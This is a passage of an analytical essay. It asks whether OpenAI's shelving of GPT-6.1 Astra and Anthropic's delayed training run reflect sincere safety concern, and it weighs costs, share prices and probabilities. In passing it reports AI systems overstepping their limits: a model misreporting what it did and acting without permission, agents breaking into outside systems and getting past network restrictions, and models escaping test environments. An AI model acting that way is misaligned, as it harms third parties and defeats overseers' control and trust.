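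## Assessing two decisions: OpenAI's shelved model and Anthropic's delayed training run

OpenAI faced almost exactly this situation in September 2026. Its new model GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in internal safety tests shortly before its planned launch, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only days earlier. OpenAI shelved the model. Two months later, Anthropic postponed training its next model, although no test had failed. Both companies cited safety, and both had other reasons to wait.

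### What each company did

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task and for telling users what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify. The New York Times also reported that the model fell short of OpenAI's safety standards, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026).

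Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes kept working without asking permission and turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe. The model was also better at finishing difficult tasks than the older version, so some customers would probably have preferred it.

OpenAI cancelled the launch but kept the model. It planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying system, which could become part of a later GPT-6 release. Its customers already had plenty of new products to choose from. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before.

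On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of *pretraining*, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits human values and intentions. The company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

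Anthropic also moved staff to safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of engineers had already left the teams that build and run its models, and that more than 100 others, including senior leaders, were following. The company had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

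Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. He wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

Much of Anthropic's other work continued. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and the 14-day rule exempts research on safety, security and alignment, as Tech Trenches pointed out. Amodei also mentioned "costly delays" in launching models, and Scripps News reported that the company was holding back the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic loses sales immediately when it holds back a finished model, so these delays could cost it more than the delay in pretraining, but outsiders can't estimate the cost without knowing which models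 are delayed and for how long.

| Question | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic delays pretraining | Anthropic waits 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the announcement cost anything? | Yes, because it tells customers that an OpenAI model misreported its actions | Little, because it admits no failure | Almost nothing |
| Who pays for the act, and when? | Shareholders, from October until a successor arrives | Shareholders, mostly when the new model goes on sale late | Researchers, who work more slowly after each new model |
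| What would it cost to go back on it? | Little, because OpenAI can release a repaired version under another name | A legal risk if the dates were false, but little if training starts before the safety work is finished | Embarrassment, if anyone found out |
| What could any developer gain from it? | Fewer accidents and lawsuits | Protection from theft, and goodwill | Influence over the law that Amodei wants |
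| What can outsiders check? | That the model is not on sale | Neither date, without help from someone inside | Nothing, unless Anthropic opens its records |

### Estimating the gross cost

The money OpenAI spent training GPT-6.1 Astra should not count toward the cost of shelving it, because OpenAI had already spent it and could not get it back either way. The company gave up only the extra profit the model would have earned before a successor replaced it, and a successor might come soon. Mowshowitz was expecting a GPT-6.2 Astra soon after Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October.

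Anthropic's loss comes later, because a model that starts training six weeks late will probably go on sale late too. The company told investors that new models drive customer usage and revenue, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about $1.3 billion a week, or $67 billion a year. OpenAI is privately held, so suppose for illustration that it sells the same amount. Suppose also that 60% of any extra revenue is profit. This is far above Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 11%, because the company must pay for most of its computers whether customers use them or not. With revenue in billions of dollars, the gross cost is:

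0.6 × (weeks late × 1.3 × extra sales + share of customers lost for a year × 67)

The assumptions in the table are invented, and deliberately wide.

| | OpenAI, low | OpenAI, high | Anthropic, low | Anthropic, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks until customers get an equivalent model | 6 | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| Extra sales the new model would have brought | 2% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Customers lost to rivals for a year | None | 2% | None | 5% |
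| Gross cost | $0.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $3.9 billion |

GPT-6.1 Astra was an update to a model that OpenAI had just launched, so its assumed sales are lower than those of Anthropic's next generation. The low estimate for Anthropic assumes that the company makes up half the lost time, perhaps because better data speeds up training. If Anthropic's revenue doubles before the new model is ready, both the low and high estimates for the company double.

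Customers who switch to a rival account for about half of Anthropic's high estimate. How many would switch depends on its lead. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. But OpenAI, its closest competitor, had also shelved one model and paused some of its training, so Anthropic had less to lose by waiting. OpenAI had no comparable help in September, when Opus 5.5 had just been released.

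The cost of the staff transfers is harder to estimate. If about 150 people move, they make up less than 3% of Anthropic's workforce of roughly 5,300. Anthropic's annual revenue is $6.6 million per employee, so 150 average employees would account for about $1 billion of it. Anthropic will lose less than that if the transferred employees' security work is also valuable to the business, and more if they were unusually important to its next model. The cost continues for as long as they stay in their new jobs, but Anthropic could move them back without telling anyone.

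The 14-day rule probably delays Anthropic's progress by much less than two weeks, since researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model made research 10% faster than the old one did, waiting 14 days would set Anthropic back by little more than one day. If it made research twice as fast, the delay would be seven days. METR's November review found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But that gain came over a year and several models, so the effect of any single model is presumably smaller. The rule would cause no delay if Anthropic needed two weeks to test each model before using it anyway.

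Anthropic can easily afford even the high estimate of $3.9 billion. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised another $81 billion in November. The sacrifice would be less than 2% of that total, and outsiders could infer little from it about whether Anthropic would accept one ten times as large.

### Subtracting the gains

OpenAI protected itself by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that exceeded its instructions. Since July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, another of its models had entered an Australian health database, and an agent had got past the company's network restrictions. On the day the news about Astra broke, another report said that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce thought their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, according to KTVU's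 *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Suppose a serious accident involving the released model would have cost OpenAI $5 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions. Shelving the model would then have saved $100 million on average if the chance of such an accident was 2%, and $1 billion if it was 20%.

If shelving the model had a gross cost of $1 billion, near the middle of the range, and being thought sincere is worth $600 million, as before, an insincere developer would shelve it if doing so saved more than $400 million in expected accident costs. That requires a chance of an accident of just over 8%. Given what happened at OpenAI that summer, 8% does not seem high for a model that did worse than its predecessor at staying within its task. An insincere developer would therefore probably have made the same decision.

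Anthropic's delay also protects the company. A thief who copied the weights of its next model could use or sell a product that cost billions to develop, and the restricted clusters also protect its research secrets. If a theft would cost Anthropic $10 billion and the extra security work lowers the chance of one by five percentage points, that work is worth $500 million to the company. Goodwill among recruits, customers and politicians, which any developer would get by announcing the delay, might be worth another $300 million. At a gross cost of $2 billion, near the middle of its range, the net cost is then $1.2 billion. An insincere developer would not pay that for a $600 million reward, so on these figures it would have started training in November.

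This conclusion is fragile. If the $2 billion is spread evenly over the six weeks, an insincere developer would copy any delay of up to 4.2 weeks. So if Anthropic would have lost two of the six weeks anyway, the remaining four would no longer distinguish a sincere developer from an insincere one.

Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason to delay the run, which was to wait for more chips. According to Hindustan Times, it expected the last of the computing capacity it had rented from SpaceXAI to arrive in December 2026. Once everything is running, it will pay about $3.1 billion a month for this capacity. A run that starts in January could use all of it, unlike one that started in November. Nobody has shown that the new model needs this capacity, and Anthropic has other suppliers. But an assessor should ask whether the wait for chips explains any of the delay before treating all six weeks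 as a sacrifice.

### What the share price can tell us

After the essay appeared, Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on November 30 and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. Tech Trenches concluded that investors did not see the six weeks as a cost.

At a valuation of about $1.3 trillion, the day's rise was worth roughly $200 billion. If even 2% of that rise was a reward for the delay, the delay more than paid for itself, and any developer with listed shares would want to copy it.

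However, several other things happened at the same time. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that copy the indexes had to buy the stock. Tech Trenches also reported this and admitted that it could not separate the effect of this buying from that of the essay. Rumors had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Anthropic did not confirm them, and some experts thought they were overblown, but investors may have taken them as a sign of a powerful new model. OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence the same day, which might have eased fears that it would exploit Anthropic's delay.

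The delay could also have worried investors without noticeably affecting the stock price. Even a $3.9 billion loss is only 0.3% of $1.3 trillion, far too small to detect in a stock that moved 15.9% in a day.

Anthropic's motives are best judged by the reaction it expected when it decided to wait. It seems to have decided before its shares were trading, and to have described the decision to investors as a risk.

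### The delay in the prospectus

Anthropic already mentioned a delay in its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. The company wrote that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new frontier base model "for more than a month", as quoted by Tech Trenches. It did so to strengthen its defenses against the theft of model weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) notes that the company also warned of a possible effect on its revenue growth.

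This was probably the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. The kind of model and the main purpose match, and the lengths are consistent, since six weeks is more than a month. But NDTV described training as already paused, so there may have been two delays totaling more than ten weeks.

If there was only one delay, investors could read about it before they bought their first shares on November 19, so the jump in the share price on November 30 could hardly have been a response to the news of a delay alone. But the essay did add the dates, the staff transfers and the 14-day rule.

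Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership. But the earlier disclosure, to investors, helps Anthropic's case. A company that invented a delay for publicity would have little reason to list it as a risk in a prospectus, where it would win no praise and a false statement could lead to a lawsuit. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic delayed something.

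But nobody outside the company saw the original November date. If Anthropic had chosen November without expecting to be ready, it could truthfully report a delay while having given up nothing. Such a report would not break the law against misleading investors, which also applies to the essay now that Anthropic's shares are trading.

Outsiders can't fully verify OpenAI's account of its decision either. They can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but the October launch date and the test results come from OpenAI. If the launch was going to be delayed until December for technical reasons, shelving the model in September gave up two fewer months of sales than it appears.

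### Objections and replies

A skeptic can call OpenAI's decision ordinary quality control, like a carmaker cancelling a car with faulty brakes. Customers don't want an agent that misreports what it has done, so shelving one need not show any special concern for humanity.

Jain's best reply is that safety and alignment involve a "trade-off". The model was better at finishing tasks, and an insincere company could have launched it with a warning and fixed the faults later. OpenAI also let Jain describe the failures publicly a day before its annual developer conference, when it would have preferred to talk about new products. Outsiders did not know about the October date, so OpenAI could have let it pass without comment. This disclosure is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than the shelving, because prosecutors and customers can use the admission against the company.

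The decision also leaves part of the danger in place, because OpenAI can cancel a product and still run the same model inside the company. OpenAI applies a particularly high standard to models it releases to users, according to Jain, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. OpenAI's separate pause on using tools with its most capable models addressed the risk from internal use more directly.

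Critics of Anthropic object to the length of the delay as well as to the unaudited dates. The six-week delay is much shorter than the roughly four months for which Anthropic held Mythos back. Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough for training to begin. The 14-day rule depends on how the company itself distinguishes safety research from capability research, and Amodei did not announce that anyone would check which jobs used a new model. Amodei wrote in the same essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

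Other critics think Anthropic was responding to pressure. Days before the company's stock market debut, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and on the day of the debut more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with the company. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. But the prospectus had just disclosed that four models had escaped from their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, so Anthropic had an incentive to look careful even if nothing new had happened.

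The best reply is that an insincere company under this pressure could have responded more easily by publishing the essay and the 14-day rule and starting training on time. Anthropic's critics had mostly attacked its use of AI to build better AI and had not asked for a delay to strengthen security. The company also acted without waiting for rivals, although Mowshowitz had concluded from its prospectus that it would not slow down alone. In his review of the November essay, he wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision.

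The 14-day rule is easier to defend as an experiment than as a sacrifice. If Congress is to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, someone has to find out whether a developer can separate safety research from capability research in practice. Anthropic could test this for two weeks and publish what it finds. But the rule provides almost no evidence of sincerity until an outsider can inspect the records.

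### How far each decision should move an observer

For each company, the answer depends mainly on whether an ordinary explanation is right. OpenAI may have shelved its model because another accident would have been too expensive. Anthropic may have delayed its training run because the run was not ready to start in November, or because protection from theft was worth the delay.

Suppose an observer is initially 40% confident that each company is sincere. If OpenAI had good selfish reasons to fear an accident, perhaps 90% of sincere developers and 80% of insincere ones would have shelved the model. If it had little to fear, the figures might be 80% and 30%. In Anthropic's case, only about half of sincere developers would have delayed alone, because many would have feared losing their place to a less careful rival. Perhaps 45% of insincere developers would have delayed if the ordinary explanation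 is right, and 15% if it is wrong.

| | Belief if the ordinary explanation is right | Belief if it is wrong | Belief if both are equally likely | Belief if the ordinary explanation is three times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 43% | 64% | 51% | 46% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 69% | 53% | 47% |

The summer's accidents make the ordinary explanation fairly convincing for OpenAI, so 46% seems reasonable. The evidence on Anthropic is more evenly balanced. The SpaceXAI chips are only a possible cause, but theft protection is a real benefit and nobody has confirmed the dates, so an observer could defend any estimate from 47% to 53%. The two decisions therefore deserve similar weight, and someone who is impressed by one but dismisses the other is probably relying on an earlier opinion.

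The 14-day rule should add almost nothing to these figures. The staff transfers might add a little if they last, because an insincere company would want its best engineers back once the publicity faded.

Later evidence could settle some of this. OpenAI could publish the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, along with the scores it required. If it then released a successor only after the scores had improved, outsiders would know that it had based its decision on the tests. If it released much the same model under a new name with the same faults, outsiders should trust its sincerity less than they did before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal messages that emerge in California's lawsuit might also show whether OpenAI shelved the model mainly because it feared another lawsuit.

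In Anthropic's case, the most useful evidence would be confirmation from METR's embedded researchers that the chips, data and staff were ready in November. That would raise the observer's belief toward 69%. Evidence that the run could not have started before January would lower it to about 43%.

January may provide a harder test. Suppose a rival has launched a better model by then, and METR reports that the promised security work is unfinished. Perhaps 60% of sincere developers would then extend the delay, compared with 10% of insincere ones. An observer who had put the probability that Anthropic is sincere at 53% should raise it to 87% if Anthropic kept waiting and lower it to 33% if it started training anyway.
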